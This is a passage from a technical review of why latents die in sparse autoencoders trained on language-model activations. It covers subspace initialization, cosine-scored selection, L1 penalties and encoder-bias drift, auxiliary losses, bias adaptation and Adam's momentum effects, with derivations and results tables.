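Effective rank and the fraction of dead latents are much more loosely related among activations of the same kind. In the Llama runs that varied width and L0, the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,664 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23. These differ by less than 2%, yet with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32, the dead fractions were 17%, 61% and 1%. For attention outputs at an L0 of 128, layer 23 had more dead latents than layer 15 at every width, although its effective rank was higher. Effective rank separates attention outputs from residual streams well, but it can't explain why the residual stream has so many more dead latents in the middle layers than in the later ones.

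The mechanism on attention outputs also can't be the same as in Evo1. With hundreds or thousands of strong directions, random latents start with nearly equal pre-activation variances, so they compete on roughly even terms. Most latents on attention outputs die, probably during training, unless the mean offset has already killed them. Wang and colleagues call low rank a root cause in one figure caption, but in their discussion leave the mechanism open and suggest optimization dynamics or competition between latents.

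### Active Subspace Initialization

Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), changes only the starting weights:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the principal components and keep the strongest $d_{\text{init}}$ of them as the columns of a matrix $V$. The default is 768 out of 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project each one onto the subspace these components span, replacing $d_i$ with $V V^{\top} d_i$.
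4. Copy the decoder into the encoder, as in any tied start, and train as usual.

The latents are not constrained to the subspace after the first step. The data and the loss stay the same, and the only extra computation is finding the components once. Any $d_{\text{init}}$ between 256 and 2,048 worked well. In a control experiment, projecting the latents onto random subspaces of the same sizes made the results worse. The benefit therefore comes from the directions in which the data varies rather than from confining the latents to fewer dimensions.

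The table gives the number of dead latents in dictionaries of 32,768 trained on attention outputs.

| Model and layer | Plain TopK | With AuxK | With ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

ASI had the lowest reconstruction error in all five cases, even at layer 7 of Llama, where it left 54 times as many dead latents as AuxK. Many of the latents AuxK keeps alive evidently add little to reconstruction. The researchers suspect that 768 directions are too many for layer 7, which has the lowest effective rank of the three Llama layers.

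The starting subspace may matter, even though the initial competition is nearly fair, because latents that turn into the subspace early can keep the rest from firing. In an idealised case where all the variance lies in 768 equally strong directions, a random latent has only 19% of its squared length in that subspace, and its pre-activations are typically 43% as large as those of a latent of the same length lying wholly inside it. All latents start at this same disadvantage, but those that fire get gradients that turn them into the subspace, and their pre-activations grow. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, a latent ranks among the top 50 when its pre-activation is about 3 standard deviations above average. Once most of the others have turned, a latent that hasn't would need nearly 7 of its own standard deviations, which practically never happens. ASI would avoid this by starting every latent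 in the subspace.

Two observations fit this account. About 98% of the latents that survived ordinary TopK training ended up nearly perpendicular to the low-variance directions, so living latents turn into the active subspace without ASI. ASI also gave little or no improvement when L0 started high and fell during training, both with JumpReLU and with a TopK dictionary whose $k$ shrank over time. In the JumpReLU runs, latents drifted out of the subspace while L0 was high, so they had lost the advantage ASI gave them by the time the selection became strict. The researchers suggest training on the strongest components alone until L0 reaches its target, and only then moving to the full space.

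On the residual stream at layer 15, ASI made little difference. The researchers expected this because the residual stream is close to full rank and usually has fewer dead latents. But 46% of latents at the same layer were dead in their run with this width and an L0 of 32, so many latents there probably die for some reason other than a poor starting subspace.

ASI also fails on Evo1, for the opposite reason. With $d_{\text{init}}$ at 768, the subspace still contains the few dominant components, and projecting away the weak ones hardly changes the ranking of the pre-activations. Simon and colleagues got low dead fractions only with a $d_{\text{init}}$ of 1 or 2, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary because it puts every latent on a single line or plane.

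The million-latent dictionary whose dead fraction fell from 87% to below 1% used both ASI and SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that updates a latent's weights and momentum only when the latent has a gradient. At 32,768 latents, ASI with ordinary Adam already reduces the number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4, leaving almost none for SparseAdam to prevent. At a million, ASI with Adam produces fewer dead latents than plain TopK but more than AuxK, so the last part of the fall, to below 1%, comes from adding SparseAdam.

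Wang and colleagues report SparseAdam's effect only in combination with ASI, so its effect alone is unknown. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and used one 50% higher with SparseAdam, which could account for a small part of the gain. The result does show that at this width, where only 50 of a million latents can be active on each token, many latents die even when they start in the right subspace.

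### Competition driven by token size

Because BatchTopK selects across a whole batch, tokens compete with each other for places. Leaving out the encoder bias, a pre-activation is a product of three factors:

$$p_i = \lVert w_i \rVert\; \lVert x_c \rVert\; \cos(x_c, w_i)$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation after subtracting the shared bias. If encoder vectors have length one, a token with $\|x_c\| = 400$ and a cosine of 0.1 with an encoder vector gives a pre-activation of 40, while a token with $\|x_c\| = 50$ and a cosine of 0.6 gives 30. BatchTopK would keep the first pre-activation and might drop the second, although the second token's activation is much better aligned with the encoder vector.

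Naihin and Stambler argue that, as a result, latents that respond to the content of tokens with shorter activations are rarely selected, so they rarely get a gradient. Activation length also barely matters to the language models they study, because each block rescales its input to a standard length before processing it. In their test on Qwen3-8B, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping the lengths.

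Their cosine-scored autoencoder replaces the pre-activation with

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a}\,\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned. At $a = 0$ the score ignores the token's length, and at $a = 1$ it is the ordinary inner product up to a constant. Training could therefore return to the usual rule, but it didn't. A single $a$ shared by all latents settled at about 0.26 at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. When each latent had its own exponent, none went above 0.5.

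Without an auxiliary loss, the new score left far fewer dead latents at some layers. At layer 27, with about 16,000 latents, an L0 of 80 and 50 million training tokens, 28.2% were dead, compared with 77.4% for the inner product. On Gemma-2-2B, the dead fraction fell from between 54% and 69% to nearly zero at all three layers tested. But at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the version with a shared exponent did slightly worse than the standard encoder (85.3% dead against 82.8%), and the version with separate exponents only reduced the dead fraction to 72.4%.

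The paper attributes the dead latents to the scoring rule rather than the dictionary's capacity, because tripling the width of the inner-product dictionary raised the dead fraction. This is a weak test, since a dictionary that leaves three quarters of its latents unused isn't short of latents, and there is no cosine dictionary of the larger width for comparison. Scoring also can't be the whole explanation, because tripling L0 along with the width brought the inner-product dictionary down to 31.2% dead, nearly as low as the cosine one. The scoring rule clearly matters at a given width and L0, but the ratio of L0 to width matters about as much.

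Comparing selection rules is more revealing. All these dictionaries have 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, and all were trained with AuxK on 50 million tokens at layer 18. AbsTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the pre-activations with the largest absolute values. The middle column is for a rule that fixes every encoder vector at length one but still counts the length of the token's activation vector in the score.

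| Selection rule | Inner product | Inner product, encoder length one | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.0% dead | not tested | 0.0% dead |
| TopK | 91.7% | 80.5% | 6.1% |
| AbsTopK | 92.4% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

With AuxK, BatchTopK is the only one of the three rules that left no inner-product latents dead. This suggests that large-norm tokens crowding out small-norm ones is not the main cause of death. If it were, BatchTopK should be the worst rule for the inner product, because under the other two a token's norm doesn't change which latents rank highest, apart from a small effect through the biases.

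Naihin and Stambler recognise this and attribute dead latents under the per-token rules to the length of the encoder vectors. Latents with long encoder vectors get large pre-activations on most tokens and take the places that other latents could have filled. The AbsTopK row supports this explanation, since fixing the lengths removed all the dead latents.

The TopK row does not fit as well. Once the encoder vectors have length one, the inner product and the cosine score with a shared exponent rank the latents on a token in the same order, again apart from the biases. Yet 80.5% of latents were dead with the inner product and 6.1% with the cosine score, so something besides the ranking must account for most of the difference. One possible cause is the size of the gradients, which grow with the token's length under the inner product. The researchers tested a loss that evens out gradients between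 long and short tokens. It barely improved how well latents matched known concepts, but they did not measure how many latents died.

Cosine scoring can also cause runaway competition between latents. In one version, each latent had its own exponent with no shared component, and 83.4% of the 65,536 latents at layer 27 were dead by the end of training, even with AuxK. The paper attributes this to a winner-take-all cascade. Latents that fired slightly more often learned larger exponents, which raised their scores on long tokens and made it harder for other latents to fire. Writing each exponent as a shared value plus an individual adjustment kept the dead fraction at 0.4%.

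The paper places the collapse at around step 5,500, when about 43,000 latents were counted as dead within 500 steps. If the paper used its usual criterion of 10 million tokens without firing, or about 4,900 steps, those latents had stopped firing within roughly the first 600 steps, while the learning rate was still warming up.

Token length has a clearer effect on what living latents learn. In the main comparison at layer 18, which used AuxK and 500 million tokens, almost no latents were dead with either the inner-product or the cosine score. But most latents in the inner-product dictionary had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of these unmatched latents' activations were on the longest quarter of tokens. The best single latent for each labelled concept classified text with an average accuracy of 0.667 in the inner-product dictionary and 0.813 in the cosine dictionary with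 separate exponents.

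## The L1 penalty and the drift of encoder biases

Researchers usually attribute dead latents in ReLU dictionaries to the L1 penalty. The penalty adds to the loss whenever a latent is active, and training can reduce it by making the latent fire less often. Ranking can't explain these dead latents, because a ReLU dictionary doesn't limit activity to a fixed number of top-ranked latents.

### The condition for staying active

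On a token where latent $i$ fires, the gradient on its activation is $\lambda - 2\,e \cdot d_i$. The error $e$ already includes the latent's own contribution. Let $r$ be the error that would remain with this one latent at zero and all others unchanged. If the decoder vector has length one, then $e \cdot d_i = r \cdot d_i - z_i$, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,(r \cdot d_i) + 2 z_i$$

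Gradient descent raises the activation only when this is negative. For an activation close to zero, that requires $r \cdot d_i > \lambda/2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best activation:

$$z_i^* = \max\!\left(0,\; r \cdot d_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 5$. If the remaining error has a projection of 4 onto the decoder direction, the best activation is 1.5. If the projection is 2, the best activation is zero, because an activation of 2 would lower the squared error by 4 but raise the penalty by 10.

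Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses $\lambda = 5$ and scales the model's activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. Its decoder vectors can have any length, but the penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vector, so the condition is the same. If the model's activations were isotropic, their projection on any direction would have a standard deviation of 1. At the start of training, when the reconstruction is close to zero, the projection on a random direction would exceed the threshold of 2.5 on about 0.6% of tokens. With zero biases, each latent fires on half of all tokens, so nearly 99% of its firings would fall below the threshold.

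The table applies this calculation to three values of $\lambda$ that Anthropic tested in autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model. The last column gives the measured L0.

| λ | Bar (λ/2) | Tokens on which a random direction clears it | Latents clearing it per token | L0 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 20,800 | 82 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.62% | 814 | 33 |
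| 10 | 5 | 0.00003% | 0.04 | 8.7 |

In the first two rows, far fewer latents fire after training than would exceed the threshold at the start, because once some latents reconstruct part of a token, less error remains for the others. In the last row, the calculation predicts almost no active latents, yet nearly nine fire on the average token. This is because real activations are far from isotropic. Along some directions, most tokens have small projections and a few have very large ones. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token's projection exceeds the threshold of 2.5 if the direction accounts for only 0.15% of the token's squared length. Along other directions, activations hardly vary. Where the standard deviation is 0.25, the threshold is ten standard deviations away, and a latent that starts there has almost no useful firings.

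Anthropic raises $\lambda$ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps by default. The bulletin gives no reason, but the survival condition suggests that the gradual increase gives latents time to turn towards useful directions before the bar reaches 2.5. After 2,000 steps $\lambda$ is only 1, and a random direction in isotropic data would still clear the bar on 31% of tokens.

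### Shrinkage without death

The term $-\lambda/2$ in the best activation is shrinkage. With $\lambda = 5$, a latent that should have an activation of 10 settles at 7.5, and one that should have 3 settles at 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the encoder has to both detect which latents should be active and estimate how strongly. The penalty is necessary for detection but biases the estimates.

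*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured how much the L1 penalty shrinks activations in a toy network that squeezes 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents with an L0 of about 4, then kept the same latents active on each input and refitted only their activations. The refit raised activations by 22.5% in the L1 dictionary and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, but changed activations by only 0.05% in the TopK dictionary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) found that L1 dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a small language model, lost up to about 25% of activation size at an L0 of 22.

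Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write that shrinkage can in turn cause dead latents. The two problems share a cause, but shrinkage need not lead to dead latents. A latent that often exceeds its activation threshold can keep firing throughout training with activations that are 2.5 too low. Refitting can correct those activations but can't revive a dead latent, since it only adjusts latents that already fire.

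Changing the penalty can also reduce shrinkage without making it easier for latents to fire. In February 2024, Anthropic described a penalty based on the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Its slope is the same as L1's for a latent on the edge of firing, but almost zero for a strongly active one. This improved the trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance, but it produced many latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic set the method aside, though its January 2025 recipe combines a tanh penalty with JumpReLU.

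### How the bias falls

The encoder bias is an additive term in the pre-activation, so its gradient equals the gradient on the activation for each token where the latent fires. If most firings don't help reconstruction, the average gradient is positive, so each training step lowers the bias.

Whether the fall ever stops depends on the decoder direction. Take isotropic activations with a standard deviation of 1, a single latent, and encoder and decoder vectors of length one. If the two vectors are identical, the activation is $d_i \cdot x + b_i$ and the gradient on every firing token is

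$$\lambda - 2\,(d_i \cdot x) + 2\,(d_i \cdot x + b_i) = \lambda + 2 b_i$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and a bias of zero, the gradient is 5, so the bias falls until it reaches −2.5, where the gradient is zero. The latent's activations have shrunk, but it still fires on the 0.6% of tokens that exceed the threshold, with exactly the best activation on each.

If the decoder direction is unrelated to the encoder direction, $d_i \cdot x$ averages zero over the tokens where the latent fires. The average gradient is then $\lambda + 2\bar z_i$, where $\bar z_i$ is the average activation on those tokens. This is positive at any bias, so training keeps lowering the bias. The latent first stops firing on tokens where its pre-activation was barely positive, then on stronger ones, until even its highest pre-activation is below zero. After that its own bias stops changing, and only a shift in the shared pre-encoder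 bias, which can take millions of steps to move far, could make the latent fire again.

Each drop in the bias also leaves the decoder with fewer tokens on which it could turn towards the encoder and save the latent.

Even a latent with matching directions can become nearly useless if other latents learn to reconstruct the same part of the input. Suppose the others explain three quarters of the variance in every direction. The remaining error then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a threshold of 2.5 is five standard deviations away, and the latent would be worth activating on only about one token in 3.5 million.

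### The ultralow density cluster

Some of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 seem to show this process partway through. In very wide ones, most latents fell into what Anthropic calls the ultralow density cluster, firing very rarely and on no recognisable pattern. The later replication found that such latents shared an encoder direction. This direction was the same for different random seeds, while the latents' decoder vectors looked random.

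In Anthropic's February 2024 bulletin, Templeton, Batson and Henighan identified the shared direction. The rare latents have almost all of their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Nearly all other latents have similar weight on these neurons, but also have large weights on others.

The proposed explanation is that these weights act as a second negative bias. The encoder in these dictionaries subtracts the shared bias from its input. A neuron that is always close to zero therefore reaches the encoder as a nearly constant number $u_j$, and its contribution to the pre-activation, $w_{ij} u_j$, is nearly constant too. When the gradient $g$ on the activation is positive, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes both the bias and this contribution:

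$$\Delta b_i = -\eta g, \qquad \Delta (w_{ij} u_j) = -\eta g\, u_j^2$$

Both changes are negative whatever the sign of $u_j$. Adam makes the second effect stronger because it moves each weight by roughly the same amount per step. With 100 such neurons and $|u_j|$ of about 0.05, the weights lower the pre-activation five times as fast as the bias does. The values of $u_j$ are the same for every latent, so all the unhelpful latents gain weight in the same direction. These values depend mainly on the language model and its data, which would explain why the direction doesn't change with the seed.

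*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes some early sparse autoencoders that penalized hidden-unit biases directly to make them more negative. It identifies a risk that the weights could compensate for the bias. In the ultralow density cluster, the weights instead add to the bias's effect.

The team measured the similar encoders, the random decoders and the weights on weakly active neurons, but its explanation for them is a hypothesis. It supposes that these latents never found a useful decoder direction, so each firing gave a gradient towards lower activation and drove their other weights to zero. It concludes that the cluster "seems to be just" the L1 penalty killing latents before they find such a direction. The team confirmed some implications on larger models, but the direct test would be to train the same dictionary without the penalty, and again without the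 shared bias. The April 2024 recipe, which left few latents dead, dropped the shared bias, but it also changed the penalty and the initialization.

### A loss on inactive latents

An encoder bias that only ever falls needs something to raise it again. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does this with a small penalty on latents that don't fire:

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\, \theta_i - p_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

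Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold. This formula uses the pre-activation $p_i$ where Anthropic's printed formula has the activation, because the bulletin calls the term the "pre-act loss". Whenever a latent is below its threshold, the gradient raises its encoder bias and lowers the threshold. Unlike AuxK, the loss works however negative the pre-activation is and does not use the reconstruction error. It therefore raises the encoder biases of useless latents as readily as those of useful ones.

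The coefficient can be tiny because each latent is inactive on nearly every token. With the recipe's default settings, the sparsity penalty has a slope of about 80 near zero by the end of training. A latent with a useless decoder direction therefore gets a downward push on its bias of about 80 each time it fires, and an upward push of 0.000003 on each token where it doesn't. By a rough calculation, these cancel at about one firing in 27 million tokens, so such a latent would still have about a 69% chance of being counted as dead over 10 million tokens.

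The balance is much better early in training, because Anthropic raises the sparsity coefficient from zero over the whole run. When the coefficient is at 1% of its final value, the same latent would fire about once in 270,000 tokens, or once every eight batches. The loss probably helps mainly by keeping latents firing during this period, while their decoders can still learn a useful direction.

Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful, but another part of its training method may also reduce the number of dead latents. The artificial gradient for the JumpReLU threshold covers a window of width 2, compared with 0.001 in *Jumping Ahead*. A latent can therefore be up to 1 below its threshold and still get a gradient that lowers the threshold if firing would help.

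Later projects have used variations of this idea. Shabalin and Piotrowski use a coefficient ten times larger for their transcoders. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision models, adds the negative of every pre-activation to the loss. This term always applies, so it also raises the pre-activations of latents that are already active. The encoder in that study's formulas has no bias, so the loss can raise a latent's average pre-activation only by turning its encoder vector towards the mean activation.

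### Adjusting biases towards a target firing rate

Chen and colleagues take the biases out of gradient descent altogether. Anthropic's starting-bias calibration sets each firing rate once, before training, while their method, Group Bias Adaptation, keeps correcting it:

1. Divide the latents into groups, each with its own target firing rate. By default there are ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.
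2. Train the weights as usual, but leave the encoder biases alone.
3. Every 50 steps, measure how often each latent has fired on recent tokens and record its highest pre-activation.
4. If a latent fires more often than its target, lower its bias by a fraction of that highest pre-activation.
5. If it fires on fewer than one token in a million, raise its bias by a fraction of the average highest pre-activation in its group.

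A latent between these limits keeps its bias, so the target acts as a ceiling. The different ceilings allow for both common and rare concepts. The method keeps every bias between −1 and 0, so it can undo a downward drift, but it cannot revive a latent whose pre-activation would be negative on every token even with a bias of zero. A large constant offset in the activations produces such latents.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on feed-forward outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba language model, with 66,000 latents and 100 million training tokens. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs about as well as TopK and clearly better than an L1 penalty. Its latents were more consistent across random seeds than TopK's, although L1's were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. These results concern the quality of the dictionary, so they don't show how many latents the bias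 rule keeps from dying.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026, ICLR version) report that a latent reliably learns a single concept when its firing rate matches the concept's frequency in the data. If so, a latent whose bias has drifted too low could fail to learn a common concept long before it stops firing.

Other methods put the target into the loss. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) uses TopK dictionaries to remove language identity from text embeddings. It penalizes a latent when a smooth estimate of its firing rate falls below a minimum, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a loss similar to AuxK to latents that are underused but not yet dead.

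### Whether L1 is the cause

The L1 penalty alone is lowest when every activation is zero, and *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) argues that this pressure toward zero encourages dead latents. The paper instead uses a penalty based on the ratio of two measures of size, which stays the same when every activation is halved. Experiments by Conjecture and by Simon and colleagues also link strong L1 penalties to more dead latents.

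But latents can die without the L1 penalty. In the calculation for an unmatched latent, the average gradient was $\lambda + 2\bar z_i$, which is still positive when $\lambda = 0$ because adding an unrelated vector makes the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, however, the downward push fades as the latent's activations approach zero, so small steps of plain gradient descent would bring the latent ever closer to inactivity without quite reaching it. The penalty keeps the push on each firing token from dropping below $\lambda$.

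Latents can die without this extra push. Most latents died in the TopK dictionaries that Chaudhry and colleagues trained, which have no L1 term, even though their abstract blames L1 for dead latents. They trained 131,072 latents at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B for about 400 million tokens, with no auxiliary loss. Their alternative, AEN, uses an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each latent, plus a small penalty on squared activations.

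| Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

AEN left fewer latents dead than TopK at every L0 but reconstructed much worse, so its extra live latents did not make up for the penalties' harm to reconstruction. On Pythia-70M with 4,096 latents, however, the method with fewer dead latents depended on L0. At an L0 of about 32, 1.3% of latents were dead with AEN and 13.9% with TopK. At about 16, 6.6% were dead with AEN and 2.3% with TopK.

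The AEN result also fits poorly with the simple account of L1 for another reason. By the paper's formula, the penalty on a latent grows as its average activation falls, up to ten times the base value. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite.) This can raise the survival threshold tenfold for latents with low average activation, which should kill more latents. Chaudhry and colleagues phase in these penalty weights only after a delay, to avoid killing latents early. They attribute the deaths under plain L1 to similar decoder directions. When two latents have nearly the same direction, a small change in the input can switch which of them the penalty favours, and a one-layer encoder can't follow such switches. But their experiments compare whole training methods and don't isolate this mechanism.

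Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty can also have very few dead latents, as the April 2024 recipe shows. Brzozowski and Chung eliminated nearly all dead latents by aligning encoders with decoders, and Norton did so by subtracting the mean activation. Both approaches kept a sparsity penalty.

A weak penalty doesn't guarantee a low dead fraction either. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues trained L1 dictionaries on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Each dictionary had 1,024 latents for 128-dimensional activations. About 75% of the latents in each were dead, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect and the researchers suspected that their penalty was too small.

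The survival condition offers an explanation. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers the threshold, but it also lets the living latents reconstruct more, which leaves less error for the rest. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, $r \cdot d_i$ is close to zero for any latent that isn't already firing, and so falls below even a very low threshold. Two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, can reconstruct any activation exactly. For 128 dimensions that takes 256 latents, a quarter of the dictionary, with up to 128 active at a time. The observed values were surprisingly close to these, with about a quarter of the latents alive and an L0 near 128 in the later feed-forward layers.

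The match could be a coincidence, and the latents may have died for other reasons. He et al. did not tie the encoder to the decoder, so many latents may have started with unrelated encoder and decoder directions. They also counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on just 50,000 inputs, which would include some latents that work but rarely activate. Retraining the same dictionaries with several larger penalties would distinguish these explanations. If the active latents had left too little error for the others to learn from, a moderately larger penalty should lower the dead fraction.

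## Learning rate and optimizer momentum

The loss determines which way a latent's weights move in each training step. The learning rate, which scales every step, and the optimizer, which turns gradients into steps, determine how far they move. A latent can die if a step is too long, even when the step is in a useful direction.

A training step that is too large can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every token, leaving it with no gradient to raise it again. Suppose a latent's highest pre-activation on any token is 0.5, and 0.4 would reconstruct that token best. Lowering it by 0.1 would be ideal, but lowering it by 0.6 leaves it at −0.1, and the latent stops firing. Overshooting upwards does much less harm, because a latent at 1.0 still fires and its next gradient pulls it back down. As a result, even if steps are as likely to raise latents as lower them, some latents will die over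 time. Simon and colleagues report that very high learning rates can send latents below zero in a single step.

### What Adam does with an isolated gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then moves the weight by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

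where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average $m$ is called the momentum. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the standard settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ covers roughly the last ten steps and $v$ roughly the last thousand.

Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square both start at zero, and Adam rescales them early in training to compensate. The correction depends on the number of steps since training began, not since the latent last fired, so it has almost no effect late in training.

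If a weight gets the same gradient in every batch, $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals $|g|$, so the weight moves by one learning rate per step. Now take a latent that has been silent for many thousands of steps, so that both averages are practically zero. It fires once, and a weight gets the gradient $g$. Then $m = 0.1\,g$ and $v = 0.001\,g^2$, and the weight moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}} \approx 3.2\,\eta$$

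The latent then goes quiet again, but the weight keeps moving. The momentum shrinks by 10% per step while $\sqrt{v}$ shrinks by only 0.05%, so the next steps are about 2.8 and 2.6 learning rates. The total is

$$\frac{3.2\,\eta}{1 - 0.9/\sqrt{0.999}} \approx 32\,\eta$$

Nine tenths of this movement happens after the latent has stopped firing. Unless $g$ is small enough for $\varepsilon$ to matter, its size cancels out, so a latent that needed only a tiny correction moves as far as one that needed a large one.

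The table gives the movement for latents that fire at regular intervals late in training, assuming the same gradient each time.

| Batches between gradients | Immediate move | Total move per gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 η | 1.0 η |
| 10 | 0.5 η | 3.2 η |
| 100 | 1.0 η | 9.8 η |
| 1,000 | 2.5 η | 25 η |
| First after a very long silence | 3.2 η | 32 η |

With larger batches, a rarely active latent goes fewer training steps between gradients. A latent that fires on one token in a million gets a gradient about every 8 batches at 131,072 tokens per batch, the size Gao and colleagues mostly use, and about every 244 batches at 4,096 tokens.

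To see the effect of moving each encoder weight by a total of 32 learning rates, take a language model with 768 dimensions, activations whose entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a learning rate of 0.0001. Suppose a latent fires at 0.5 on one token, and the gradient update lowers that value. The first step moves each encoder weight by 0.00032, against the sign of the matching input entry. Together, the 768 changes lower the pre-activation on this token by about 0.19, so the latent would still fire there, at 0.31. If no similar token turns up in the next few batches, however, momentum carries the pre-activation below zero on the third step and eventually leaves it at about −1.4.

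On an unrelated token, the same weight changes mostly cancel, shifting the pre-activation by only about 0.09 in either direction. This kind of death is therefore mainly a risk for a latent that fires only on similar tokens, as a good latent for a rare concept does. A large constant offset makes all tokens similar in this sense, which puts other latents at risk too. Momentum also pushes the latent's pre-activation lower than the first step alone would have, so the shared bias has to shift further before the latent can fire again.

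The total movement from an isolated gradient depends mostly on $\beta_2$, while $\beta_1$ determines how that movement spreads over time. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the weight moves by one learning rate in the first step and about ten in total. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero stops the weight from drifting while its gradient is zero, but the full movement then happens in a single step, which is about 32 learning rates when $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

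### Evidence from other networks

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, named this problem stale momentum. They trained a TopK network with one hidden layer to classify small images, starting with all neurons active and gradually lowering $k$ so that every neuron could learn. After $k$ reached its target, Adam and RMSProp, a similar optimizer without momentum, kept killing neurons for the rest of training. Plain gradient descent with momentum killed none. In an ordinary ReLU network trained on the same images, Adam or RMSProp killed up to 95% of neurons, with little effect on accuracy.

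Two possible causes of neuron death are weight drift while a neuron is silent and large updates when it fires again. RMSProp never moves a silent neuron's weights, so drift can't explain the neurons that died under it. Bricken, Davies and colleagues found that it also produced the largest updates of any optimizer they tested, especially when a neuron fired again after a period of silence. They therefore attribute the deaths more to these updates than to drift.

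The jump is large because $v$, a slow average of squared gradients, takes in only a thousandth of the new squared gradient, which leaves the denominator $\sqrt{v}$ too small. They write instead that $\sqrt{v}$ decays slowly, stays large and so makes new gradients explode, but a large denominator would make the step smaller. The momentum decays while a latent is inactive, to 1% of its value after 44 steps, although Wang and colleagues describe it as accumulating.

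The effect also depends on the data. When Bricken, Davies and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with compressed versions of the images, Adam and RMSProp no longer left dead neurons during pretraining.

Related failures occur in ReLU networks when the training task changes abruptly, because gradients suddenly grow while $v$ still reflects the earlier, smaller ones. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that most of a network's ReLU units became inactive after such a change under default Adam. Raising $\varepsilon$, which sets a minimum for the denominator, and shortening the memory of $v$ prevented this. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) shows how a unit's pre-activations can all turn negative within a few steps. In its test on handwritten digits with random labels, resetting Adam's averages before the labels changed roughly halved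 the number of dead units, which suggests that stale averages caused much of the problem in that test, but not all of it.

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) argues that units with very small gradients are the most at risk of dying, because a few noisy updates can then produce huge random steps. It predicts that a larger $\varepsilon$ would leave fewer units dead, but does not test this.

Another suggestion is to bring $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ closer together. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites work in reinforcement learning where this reduced some instabilities. How far an isolated gradient moves a weight depends on which value changes. The total movement is about 6 times the learning rate when both are 0.9, and about 63 times, spread over thousands of steps, when both are 0.999.

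Adam can kill units this way in these networks, but none of them is a sparse autoencoder, and the share of dead latents it causes in a large dictionary is unknown. Sparse autoencoders trained with ordinary Adam can have very few dead latents. In the eight runs of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which used default Adam settings and a learning rate of 0.0001, at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. Those runs also used an auxiliary loss, which may have revived some latents that Adam had killed.

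### SparseAdam

SparseAdam doesn't update a weight, its $m$ or its $v$ in any batch where the weight has no gradient. In the worked example, the weight would move by 3.2 times the learning rate when the latent fired and then stop, leaving the pre-activation at 0.31 instead of −1.4.

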